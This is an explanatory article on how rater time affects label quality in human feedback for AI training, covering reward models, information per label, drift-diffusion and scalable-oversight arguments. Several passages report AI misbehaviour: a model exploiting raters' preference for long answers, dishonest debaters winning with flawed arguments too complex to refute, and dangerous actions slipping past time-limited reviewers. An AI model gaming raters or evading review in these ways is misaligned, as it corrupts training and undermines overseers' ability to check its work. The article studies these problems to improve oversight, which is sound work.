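# Rater Time and Label Quality in Human Feedback: The Trade-off and How to Improve It

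## Why rater time is scarce and what it buys

Human feedback means using people's judgements of an AI system's outputs to train or check that system. Developers rely on it because nobody can write exact rules for most of what they want from a model, but people can often tell which of two answers is more helpful even if they can't define a helpful answer. The people who give these judgements are called raters, and each judgement they record is a label, such as "A is better than B" or "this claim is false".

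A rater who skims two long answers in thirty seconds will often pick the wrong one. With half an hour and a search engine, the same rater will usually do better, but will produce one label instead of sixty. Whoever collects labels has to decide how many to give up for more reliable ones. They can also get more out of the same rater time by improving the protocol, which is the whole procedure behind a label: what the rater sees and in what order, what question the rater answers, with what help, and for how long.

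### How judgements train a model

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins with a model that has already learned to continue text from a large part of the internet. The developers give this model a prompt and sample two or more answers. Raters compare the answers and pick the better one. From many thousands of these comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons:

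P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. During reinforcement learning, the original model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters because this stage needs far more judgements than people could supply. Raters still have work to do, though. Irving and Askell (2019) point out in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that the questions have to change as the system learns to do new things, since a model of what people prefer is accurate only where it has relevant data.

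A single label, right or wrong, therefore affects the scores of many outputs. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, described an early example in Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024). His team at OpenAI had capped the number of words in an answer. Raters liked long answers and fancy words, so the model learned to hit the cap every time and to use longer words. Once the team corrected for length, much of the apparent improvement disappeared.

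The raters in Irving's example shared a bias towards long words, and training then optimised for that bias. This error was systematic, so ten times as many labels of the same kind would only have made the reward model reproduce it more precisely. Combining many labels does reduce random error. If the raters had merely been careless, some favouring the longer answer and some the shorter, their mistakes would have largely cancelled out in the reward model.

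### Where people still judge

By 2026, human labels are one training signal among several. Programs can test code and check mathematical answers, and these automatic checks have driven much of the recent progress in both fields. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that they are harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. For such tasks, developers can ask another AI model to judge. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving said he believes the large companies have trained on such machine judgements, alongside checkable tasks, since OpenAI's o1 model, though he was not at those companies in that period and does not know for certain. He expects machine judgement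 to work for some less clearly defined tasks but fail as tasks become fuzzier. He thinks companies also buy data from people once they see from everyday use what their models lack.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has found tasks where machine judgement falls short. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR now places newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where a year ago models fell clearly below it. Automatic tests evidently pass some poor work too, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the measured performance of AI agents drops substantially when the scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic.

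People are therefore needed to check the automatic judges, even where those judges do most of the scoring. Irving told Clearer Thinking that most of the computation in his own research runs without a person, but it simulates a procedure with a person in it, and the researchers keep checking the simulation against real people. Developers may use a label from such a check to decide whether to trust a machine judge that goes on to score millions of outputs, so the label seems worth more than half a minute of a rater's time.

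### What a label costs

People are "slow and expensive relative to computers", as Irving and Askell put it. A hundred thousand comparisons at five minutes each take about 8,300 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for four people. At an hour each, they take a year of full-time work for fifty people.

Extra time mostly lets raters think in a different way. Irving and Askell expect direct answers to reflect fast, heuristic judgement, when the aim is to capture slow deliberation too. Some questions also require specialist knowledge that the rater lacks, or more reasoning than anyone can do in a short sitting. More time helps with all of these problems, but unevenly, because a rater who can look up a definition in a minute still can't learn medicine in an hour. Irving thinks people get much better with a little reflection and a little help, a view he offered to Clearer Thinking as a rough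 model of the world, not a measurement.

Meanwhile, the outputs are getting longer. METR summarises progress with a "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. According to Newsroom America, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original plot, or eightfold in a year. In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

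A time horizon is based on how long the work takes to do, and reviewing it normally takes less time. Even so, a rater who spends five minutes on the result of a task that would take a skilled person twenty hours spends only about 0.4% of that time on it. If a proper review takes a tenth as long as the work, each label takes two hours, and the hundred thousand labels would take a hundred people a year. The horizon is a less certain guide to difficulty. Fithian recomputed it from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for an AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Hours are still the relevant quantity for planning a rating budget, because someone has to read what the system made.

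### The effort-quality frontier

To compare ways of spending rater time, one needs a measure of what a label is worth. Accuracy is the simplest: how often labels match the ground truth, meaning the answer known from established facts, from tests, or from experts with far more time. A second measure is informativeness, which is how much a label reduces uncertainty about which output is really better or whether a claim is true. Its unit is the bit, and one bit settles a question that stood at fifty-fifty. If a rater is right with probability p, whichever answer is the better one, a label on such a question carries

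1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A label from a rater with 50% accuracy carries no information. At 60% accuracy it carries about 0.03 bits, and at 80% about 0.28 bits, so a rater who improves from 60% to 80% gives more than nine times as much information per label.

A protocol for choosing between two answers traces a curve on a graph of accuracy against rater minutes per label. The curve starts at 50%, where the rater is guessing, typically climbs quickly, and then flattens as the rater finds less in each extra minute. The curves of two protocols may cross. The effort-quality frontier is the best label quality that a given set of protocols can reach at each amount of rater time. It is a Pareto frontier, meaning that from any point on it, getting better labels requires either more rater time or a protocol from outside the set. The table gives invented figures for two protocols.

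| Minutes per label | Compare two whole answers | Compare them with a doubtful passage marked | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 53% | 58% |
| 5 | 66% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| 60 | 78% | 84% | 84% |

Suppose a project collects five-minute comparisons of whole answers and gets 66% of them right. It could raise accuracy to 74% by keeping the protocol and giving raters twenty minutes, four times as long, which moves it along the curve of accuracy against time. It could also reach 74% in the same five minutes by marking a doubtful passage for the rater, which moves the curve itself. Anyone assessing a rating scheme has to separate these two effects. If a team introduces a new interface and its raters also start taking longer, better labels alone don't show that the interface helped.

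The ranking in the table reverses at one minute, because a marked passage is little use to a rater who has no time to read the text around it. Which protocol is better therefore depends on how many minutes raters have, as well as on the raters and the task. The graph also leaves out some resources, such as the computing power behind any AI help and the weeks that researchers spend designing the protocol.

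### Oversight as a question of price

Scalable oversight is the search for techniques that let people assess an AI's actions even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the central use of these techniques is for actions that people would eventually understand if they investigated for long enough, but that are far too numerous to investigate individually that way. He considered this more central than the usual motivation, which is actions too subtle for any human to understand. In the central case, good oversight techniques "push out the Pareto frontier of oversight quality vs cost".

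Shlegeris argues that a developer with many actions to oversee has to settle on an amount of human labour per action, which will be far less than the labour available to the whole project. That amount determines how subtle a problem the overseers can catch. He also expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not far beyond human ability. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would stay hidden if the whole project's labour went into examining it, but very plausible that a reviewer would miss it with only the usual labour per action.

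The discussion below his post includes an example. Someone asks an AI to fix a bug, and it writes code, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. To do that well, the reviewer must understand parts of the existing code, the new tests and the purpose of the fix, and may want to read through everything the AI did along the way. A competent programmer can do this without knowing the best possible fix, but it takes a long time.

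Shlegeris adds that oversight can fail because it is slow as well as because it is expensive. An agent that needs approval for a risky step sits idle during the review, and training that continually updates a model on new judgements works worse when those judgements arrive late. Two protocols that use the same amount of rater time can therefore differ in usefulness if one takes a day longer to return an answer.

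Shlegeris claimed little originality for these ideas, and Irving had been making a related case for some years. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said the goal was to take what a person would conclude after thinking very carefully for a very long time and compress it into something a training algorithm can use. He described work on the human side as partly "an engineering process of debugging the humans". In 2024 he told Clearer Thinking that if human judgement supplies the reward, much of alignment will consist of "engineering this human protocol" so that it yields better information. He also said that nobody can think for an hour about every piece of a book, but a rater can spend nearly all the available time on its sketchiest part if the AI has an incentive to point that part out.

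Some of this engineering is mundane. DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue system that answered questions using web search, had a long list of rules, and its raters filled in different forms depending on whether they were judging accuracy or a particular kind of bad behaviour. At first, some people conversed with the system and others rated the conversations. According to Irving, labels were much better when the same people alternated between the two jobs, even though they rated conversations that others had held, because they were familiar with how the system behaved. He gave no figures for the improvement.

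He also described how raters could reuse experts' reasoning. Sparrow was not supposed to pose as a doctor, but it could properly explain what a white blood cell is, and the boundary between medicine and biology is vague. Doctors, biologists and ethicists could spend days deciding where the boundary lies and write down the result. A rater could then apply it in a minute, without being able to work it out alone. This takes a lot of expert time, but the developer needs it only once and can use the result for every later label.

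### When more minutes do not help

All this assumes that more rater time keeps bringing labels closer to the right answer, which may not be true for some outputs. Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would use up the whole project's budget, making the check impossible in practice. He treats these cases as less central, but Irving focused on them when speaking to 80,000 Hours in 2026. Irving expects a sudden shift as systems pass human ability, because people will no longer understand what they are rewarding, and he thinks full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. If he is right about the timing, money could be the main limit on oversight for only a short time.

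Irving's main evidence is an experiment with people. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of human debaters argue about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She fixed several flaws in the procedure but could not fix one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater might well sense that something was wrong, but the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it. To the judge, the argument then looked sound and unanswered. Irving says there is still no good solution, and he expects other oversight methods to be open to the same failure.

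Systematic error also limits how much extra rater time can help. In a forum comment, Irving treats debate and similar methods as shortcuts through a huge examination that would, in principle, follow every branch of every argument. If the judges share a bias, even the full examination can go wrong, and a faithful shortcut will reproduce its mistake. He leaves open the possibility that some protocols withstand some kinds of shared bias, in which case a better protocol could prevent errors that no amount of extra rater time would.

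For someone designing a rating scheme, the disagreement is about how accuracy changes as raters get more time. In the situation Shlegeris has in mind, accuracy is still rising when the money runs out, so more minutes or a more efficient protocol will help. Irving worries about a situation in which accuracy has levelled off well short of the truth. Poor five-minute labels are consistent with either. Where the ground truth is known, the designer can tell the two apart by giving raters five minutes, then an hour, then a day, and checking whether accuracy improves. This test doesn't work on questions that nobody can yet answer, because the longer judgements can't be scored.

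## Measuring rater time and the quality of judgements

The effect of rater time on accuracy is hard to measure. Plotting accuracy against time per label, using the records of a finished labelling project, will often give the wrong curve because raters spend longer on questions they find hard. The slowest labels can therefore be the least accurate, even if every rater would have done better with more time.

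The same thing happens in the laboratory when every question is equally hard. Shevinsky and Reinagel (2019), in *The Interaction Between Elapsed Time and Decision Accuracy*, gave people and rats the same task of judging visual motion. The people made more errors on the trials where they took longer, while the rats made fewer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found a similar pattern among people who compared chatbot answers. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. This doesn't mean that reading faster would have improved their judgements.

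The designer therefore has to set the time, not just observe it. One workable design randomly assigns each question in a pool with known answers to a limit of one, two or four minutes. Each limit then gets about the same mix of easy and hard questions, and the accuracy at each limit is a point on the curve. Every rater should work at all the limits, on different questions, so that fast readers aren't concentrated at one limit. The horizontal axis should show the average time raters actually used, since people with four minutes may finish in three. (The section on searching for better protocols covers how many questions this takes.) Another design needs fewer questions because it asks the same rater for a provisional answer after one, two and four minutes. But the interruptions take time too, and raters may stick to an answer once they have given it.

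### What the clock should count

Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers to judge how relevant web pages were to a search query. Their software recorded when each worker began reading, clicked a button to reveal the answer options, and chose one. Workers who compared two pages took 34.2 seconds on average, including 1.8 seconds after the click. Workers who graded a single page took 24.2 seconds, including 2.6 seconds after the click. Comparing therefore took about 40% longer than grading overall, although workers chose an answer faster once they saw the options.

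A budget depends on the total time raters spend on the job. Separating reading time from deciding time is still useful for finding where to save time, because better answer buttons can't save much when reading takes 95% of the total. The split probably understates the time spent deciding, as most people will have started to make up their minds while they read.

The median time for those comparisons was 25 seconds, well below the mean, because a few took very long. The mean is the right figure for costs, since multiplying it by the number of labels gives the total time, but it includes interruptions as well as real work. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional annotators as they compared chatbot answers, from the start of each item to the final click on a rating, leaving out idle pauses of more than 30 seconds. The mean was 56 to 57 seconds and the median 47 to 48.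 The 30-second rule seems reasonable for short chatbot answers. But a rater judging a twenty-page report could easily read or think for half a minute without touching the mouse, and the rule would exclude that work. Trying several cut-offs would show whether the choice changes the ranking of protocols.

Outliers need similar care. *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, a study of quick decisions, excluded responses faster than a tenth of a second or slower than five seconds, about 0.3% of the data. De Langis and colleagues instead dropped trials in which the rater had read less than 10% of the words, about 1.9% of the total. Their rule is useful because it checks whether the rater did the work. But in a live project, the careless labels would still cost money and might still reach the reward model, so an accurate curve of quality against time should include them, or at least be reported both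 with and without them.

To find out what raters had read, de Langis and colleagues blurred all the text except what lay under the mouse pointer. This worked, but some raters in the pilot complained that it slowed them down, a drawback in a study of time. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, left the text unblurred and recorded mouse position and gaze (through a webcam) about ten times a second. The mouse followed the eyes closely on medium and long answers, where people have to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. An ordinary mouse log may therefore be enough for long outputs, and it takes no extra rater time. Asking for reasons adds much more time. When He and colleagues had annotators watch a replay of each judgement and explain it aloud, the explanation took about five times as long as the judgement.

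If raters answer several questions about an item, each question needs its own timer. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times to estimate how strongly raters preferred one answer, on the theory that people decide quickly when the preference is strong. They compared times only within one rater, because some people are faster than others. The times still didn't help on MultiPref, a public set of human comparisons. They think this is probably because MultiPref's annotators also had to record the strength of the preference, rate several qualities and give justifications, all of which lengthened the recorded time.

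Rater time includes more than the time spent producing usable labels. Workers in Chang and colleagues' study had to choose topics, read instructions and calibrate a webcam before starting, and fill in three pages of questions before claiming their payment. Hui and Berberich's workers took a qualifying quiz, and each page had eight comparisons plus a ninth whose answer the researchers already knew. If the ninth took as long as the others, a ninth of the working time produced no new label. Platforms that pay by the completed page may not pay for the quiz, the search for suitable tasks or rejected work. A designer who leaves this time out will underestimate the cost of short tasks and probably underpay the people doing them.

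### Why agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) mentions that designers can check labels by seeing whether raters agree with each other or with "gold" labels that the designers made themselves. Comparing raters' labels with gold labels measures accuracy, provided the gold labels are right. Comparing raters with each other requires no gold labels, but the results are harder to interpret.

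Part of the problem is chance, since two people flipping coins agree half the time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend statistics that correct for this: Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa for more if everyone sees every item, and Krippendorff's alpha if not. They all have roughly the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

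so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose two raters each answer balanced yes/no questions with accuracy p, and their errors are independent. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and kappa is (2p − 1)². Two raters at 70% accuracy agree on 58% of questions, for a kappa of only 0.16. De Langis and colleagues found an alpha of 0.25, which by the same reasoning would suggest an accuracy of 75%. But this estimate assumes independent errors, which cannot be checked from agreement alone. For example, raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly but may be right only half the time.

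Attempts to raise agreement can make labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by type of violence and achieved the high agreement they were aiming for, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement also depends on the answer options. In Hui and Berberich's study, Fleiss' kappa was 0.50 when workers had to pick one of two pages and 0.25 when they could also call the pages equivalent, so kappa is a poor way to compare protocols that offer different choices.

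Low agreement is acceptable on some questions. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with one observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears, from those where people have to draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Tasks of the second kind may have no single correct label, so the designer has to decide whose considered opinion to treat as the ground truth before accuracy can be measured. When there is a right answer, agreement is most useful as an easy way to notice problems. For example, a sudden drop may mean that the instructions are confusing.

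### Making an answer key for hard questions

Questions that are hard for raters tend to be ones for which nobody has an answer key. One solution is to take an answer believed to be sound and plant an error in it, such as a changed drug dose or a broken line of code, so that the designer knows which version is worse. Planting errors takes little effort, and the designer can make them as subtle as needed. Some answers have to be left unchanged, or a rater who calls everything flawed will get a perfect score. The original may also contain a mistake nobody knew about, and a rater who finds it will lose a mark. The larger worry is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. A model trained on human feedback may have learned to make the mistakes that raters overlook, and a designer is unlikely to think of those.

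Another approach is to hide the source text from raters or show it to them only briefly. The question writers have read the whole text, so the answer key is reliable even though the questions are hard for the raters. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) used a version of this, giving people limited time with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Raters in such a test lack access to the text rather than expertise, so a protocol that works by showing them the right quotation may do very well here but fail on a mathematical proof, where there is no quotation to show.

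The third source of correct answers is people who know more than the raters or have more time. Anthropic's general design uses tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists fail, and its other test was MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. Hui and Berberich took their answer key from the trained assessors of TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations. Experts also make mistakes, which distort the measurement. If a rater is right on 80% of yes/no questions, an expert is right on 90%, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 74% of questions, which makes the rater look less accurate than they are. If the rater instead makes every mistake the expert makes, they will agree on 90%, which makes the rater look more accurate. An expert key is therefore least reliable for detecting errors that experts and raters share.

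Raters shouldn't be able to tell which questions are tests. If they can, they will take more care over them. Hui and Berberich mixed test questions in with the ordinary work and stopped using workers whose accuracy on them fell below 70%. This is sensible, but some workers pass by luck, so researchers should use new test questions to measure the accuracy of those who remain.

### Bits per label and bits per minute

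To choose between a 70% label that takes one minute and an 85% label that takes four, one has to know what each is worth. By the formula in the first section, a label of accuracy p on a balanced yes/no question carries 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains. Dividing by the minutes gives the yield of the rater's time. Take an invented rater with three points on the curve:

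| Minutes per label | Accuracy | Bits per label | Bits per minute | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.119 | 0.119 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.278 | 0.139 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 85% | 0.390 | 0.098 | 5.9 |

Two minutes is the best choice here because the second minute more than doubles the information in the label, while the third and fourth together add only 40%. If a better protocol got the same rater to 80% accuracy in one minute, the yield would double to 0.278 bits a minute. To match that yield at two minutes per label, the rater's accuracy would have to rise from 80% to about 91%.

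Overhead can make longer judgements a better use of rater time, because it takes the same time however long the rater spends judging. If instructions, page loading and test questions add three minutes to each label, the four-minute judgement is as efficient as the two-minute one. With more overhead than that, it is more efficient.

These figures assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, notes that people auditing an AI system's actions may instead find that nearly all of them are fine. If one action in ten is bad, an auditor who is right 80% of the time on both good and bad actions provides about 0.10 bits per label, not 0.28. An auditor who always answers "fine" is 90% accurate but provides no information. Accuracy alone is misleading in such cases, so the designer should record missed problems and false alarms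 separately.

Labels also carry more information if raters can mark which ones are guesses. Suppose the 70% rater is right 90% of the time on half the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Marking the guesses raises the average information per label from 0.119 bits to 0.27, with no change in accuracy. This only works if the rater is calibrated, meaning that labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The same questions with known answers can test this. AISI lists as an open problem whether weighting labels by stated confidence improves training. Kaufmann and colleagues have some indirect evidence. Using raters' own reports that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved their reward model by 0.6 percentage points on a standard test, which could easily be chance, while using the agreement among four raters improved it by 3.0 points. Strength of preference isn't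 quite the same as confidence, and two levels are crude, but this is some reason to check self-reports before relying on them.

### Why accuracy rises and then flattens

Psychologists usually explain the trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision between two options as a running tally of evidence that starts at zero. At each moment the tally moves towards the right answer by a small average amount, plus random noise. When it reaches a threshold on either side, the person answers. The model needs a drift rate μ (how much evidence arrives per unit of time), a noise level σ, and a threshold z, which represents caution. Goldfarb, Leonard and colleagues (2014), in *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models*, give formulas which, for a tally that starts at zero, become

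accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μz/σ²))

mean decision time = (z/μ) tanh(μz/σ²).

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when that is small and levels off at 1. A fixed amount is then added for everything that isn't deciding. Eliminating z gives the curve itself, the mean time needed for accuracy p:

time = (σ²/2μ²) (2p − 1) ln(p/(1 − p)).

If a rater reaches 70% accuracy after one minute of deciding, reaching 80% takes about two and a half minutes, 90% just over five, and 95% nearly eight. Each additional percentage point takes longer than the last, as in the table of invented figures.

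The formula also separates the two ways of getting better labels. A more cautious rater raises z and moves along the curve, becoming more accurate but slower. A higher drift rate, μ, makes the rater both more accurate and faster, as Zhang and Rowe (2014) explain in *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*. Because μ is squared in the formula, a protocol that doubles the rate at which useful evidence reaches the rater gives the same accuracy in a quarter of the deciding time, but it doesn't reduce the fixed time.

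If the drift rate is proportional to the difference in quality between two answers, the accuracy formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models, with 2μz/σ² in place of the difference in scores. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) applies the drift-diffusion model to people who label AI outputs and notes that it reduces to Bradley–Terry if one ignores response time. As a result, the same difference in quality will look larger with cautious raters than with hasty ones, because cautious raters choose the better answer more consistently.

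The model suggests that very easy and very hard questions both deserve little time. Masís, Chapman and colleagues (2023), in *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, illustrate this with a quiz that pays for each correct answer. On a subject you know, it is worth spending some time on each question. On a subject you know nothing about, you should guess as fast as you can and move on. At the other end, if the answer is obvious, there is nothing to wait for. Goldfarb and colleagues give the threshold that maximises correct answers per unit of time. If e is the error rate at that threshold, then

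decision time / fixed time = 1 / [1/(e ln((1 − e)/e)) + 1/(1 − 2e)].

With a minute of fixed time per item, this comes to about 3 seconds of deciding on a very easy question (e = 1%), 11 seconds when e is 20%, and 3 seconds on a very hard question (e = 45%).

A rating project should depart from the quiz strategy by letting raters skip hopeless questions to save time. A blind guess earns half a correct answer on average in a quiz, but as a label it carries no information. The conclusion about where the time should go still holds, because the number of bits gained per minute of deciding falls with the square of the drift rate. A question that supplies evidence at a third of the speed yields at most a ninth of the information per minute. But raters first have to read enough to tell which kind of question they have. According to AISI, it is still unknown whether people can learn to do this and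 whether they already do it when judging AI outputs.

Masís and colleagues collected data from rats that learned to tell two kinds of object apart for a reward of water. After training, most rats were close to the best balance of speed and accuracy. Early on they were much slower than that balance required, but the slowness helped them learn and so do better later. New raters who get feedback may deserve extra time for the same reason, though this is a large extrapolation from rats looking at pictures.

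Reading a legal argument is very different from making a quick visual decision. The basic model assumes that evidence arrives at a constant rate, called the drift rate, which is hard to believe when a rater finds the crucial error on page nine. It also predicts that right and wrong answers take equally long, contrary to what Shevinsky and Reinagel saw in people. Nguyen and Reinagel show in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference* (2022) that the model can reproduce the human pattern if the drift rate varies from trial to trial. More importantly for oversight, the basic model implies that accuracy approaches 100% with enough time. This fails when the evidence points the wrong way, as it might with a fluent but false answer. The drift rate is then negative, and a more careful rater is more likely to be wrong. If that happens on a fifth of questions, accuracy will level off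 at 80% however long the raters take.

### What more votes can and cannot fix

Bits per minute counts each label separately, which can mislead when several raters judge the same question. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. In the example above, that took three rater-minutes, while one rater working for two minutes reached 80%. Three labels at 0.119 bits each would give 0.356 bits if their information simply added, but the majority verdict carries only 0.247 because the labels partly repeat each other. Keeping the vote split, so that 3–0 is stronger evidence than 2–1, raises this to 0.305.

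This is the good case, in which the errors are random. A second pool of raters could also be 70% accurate on average, but be right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and only 10% of the time on the rest, where something misleads them all.

| Raters per question | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, shared bias on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
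| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.0% |
| Very many | close to 100% | 80.0% |

Voting reduces random error but not systematic error. It makes labels worse on the misleading questions, where the majority of three raters is correct less than 3% of the time. The biased and independent pools have the same accuracy and the same bits per minute when measured one label at a time. Measuring agreement would favour the biased pool, because two of its raters agree on 76% of questions, compared with 58% for the independent pool.

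De Langis and colleagues describe a habit that might produce this kind of error. Their raters tended to skip words near the end of an answer, especially the answer they rejected. Raters who disagreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who agreed. The researchers take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. They may be right, but if all the raters skip the last paragraph, they will all miss an error there and still agree with each other.

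To tell the two kinds of error apart, the designer needs several raters on each question with a known answer. If the mistakes are scattered across questions, more votes will help. If they cluster on the same questions, the designer should read those questions to find out what the raters are missing. The next section covers how many raters to budget for ordinary questions.

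## How much time to spend on each label

A project with 1,000 rater hours can collect 30,000 labels at two minutes each or 3,000 at twenty. Bits per minute is a first way to compare these options, but it treats every label as equally useful. A reward model usually learns less from its thirty-thousandth label than from its hundredth, so a large project may benefit from collecting fewer, better labels. AISI lists as an open problem whether giving raters more time to reflect helps or hurts alignment, given that they then produce less training data.

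### Cheap labels first, careful labels after

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the trade-off without any human raters. They used yes/no versions of standard language tests, such as picking a plausible end to a story or answering science exam questions. The costly labels were the tests' own correct answers, which they priced at $1 each in an invented currency. The cheap labels, at $0.10, came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a small model that they had trained on 8,000 correct answers and that stood in for an unreliable rater. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, then learned first from cheap labels and afterwards from costly labels on other questions. For each budget, they looked for the best split. These are the averages over three tests:

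| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | all |
| $65 | 70% | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none |

With a budget of $257, the best plan spent about half the money on cheap labels, which made up 90% of the total. With $1,025, the best plan spent only about 4% on them. Mallen and Belrose explain that cheap labels are right often enough to improve the model at first, but after a while it has learned most of what it can from them, and money is better spent on correct answers. A project that can afford enough correct answers to bring the model to that point doesn't need cheap labels at all.

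If a careful label takes ten minutes and a quick one takes one, $65 corresponds to about 11 rater hours and $1,025 to about 171. Many labelling projects are larger than that, which would favour careful labels if the same thresholds applied to human raters. The three regimes (all cheap, mixed, all costly) seem likely to carry over to human raters, but the dollar thresholds don't. One reason is that the model probably had most of the relevant knowledge before training and mainly had to learn what the task was. Teaching it something new could take far more examples. Hurried people also make different mistakes from a small model. If they all prefer long answers, the larger model may learn that preference very easily.

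Using the same labels better can improve accuracy almost as much as a bigger budget. Putting two labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget, and cheap labels were good enough for these examples. Spending four times as much without the examples raised accuracy to 77%.

### What later work adds

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested careful labelling by having the same human annotators check pairs of answers in three ways, then training a reward model on each set of results. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and by 3.2 with the full procedure, in which they also checked facts with a search engine and consulted AI models.

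Each way of checking used a different set of pairs, and the choice of set alone could change the result by up to 0.6 points. This makes the gains of 0.4 and 1.1 hard to tell apart, but the gain of 3.2 is clearly larger. Liu and colleagues don't report times for each procedure, only that pairs across the whole project took ten seconds to five minutes each, at a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Their result shows that a more thorough procedure can help, but not how much of the gain came from the extra time and how much from the tools.

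They also found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs barely improved the reward model, while 290,000 checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. AI judges guided by human labels did most of this checking. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) reports that a small reward model did better with 20,000 rigorously made human labels than with 240,000 labels from GPT. The two datasets differ in more than how carefully they were labeled, so this is only weak evidence about the effect of time spent on each label.

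Quantity still matters once quality is high. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), 100 worked solutions chosen for quality did as well as 1,000 on two specialist benchmarks, but the score on one benchmark rose from 0.489 with 100 solutions to 0.526 with all the available solutions.

A team can also use a few careful labels to generate many more. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 careful labels to train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, and then uses the probe to relabel the rest of the data. Training directly on careful labels took between 1,000 and 2,500 of them to match this. A team with a fixed number of hours could therefore spend two to five times as long on each label and get an equally good model. However, models trained on the probe's labels only occasionally beat models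 trained on the full original set of 50,000.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends more effort per comparison when human labels are the bottleneck, and more comparisons when labels are cheap. The extra effort is picking the best of N answers before comparing it with another. The paper estimates that this takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. Finding the best of eight answers takes three rounds but seven comparisons, so the method takes more rater effort than the paper estimates, unless raters can judge all the answers at a glance, as they might with pictures.

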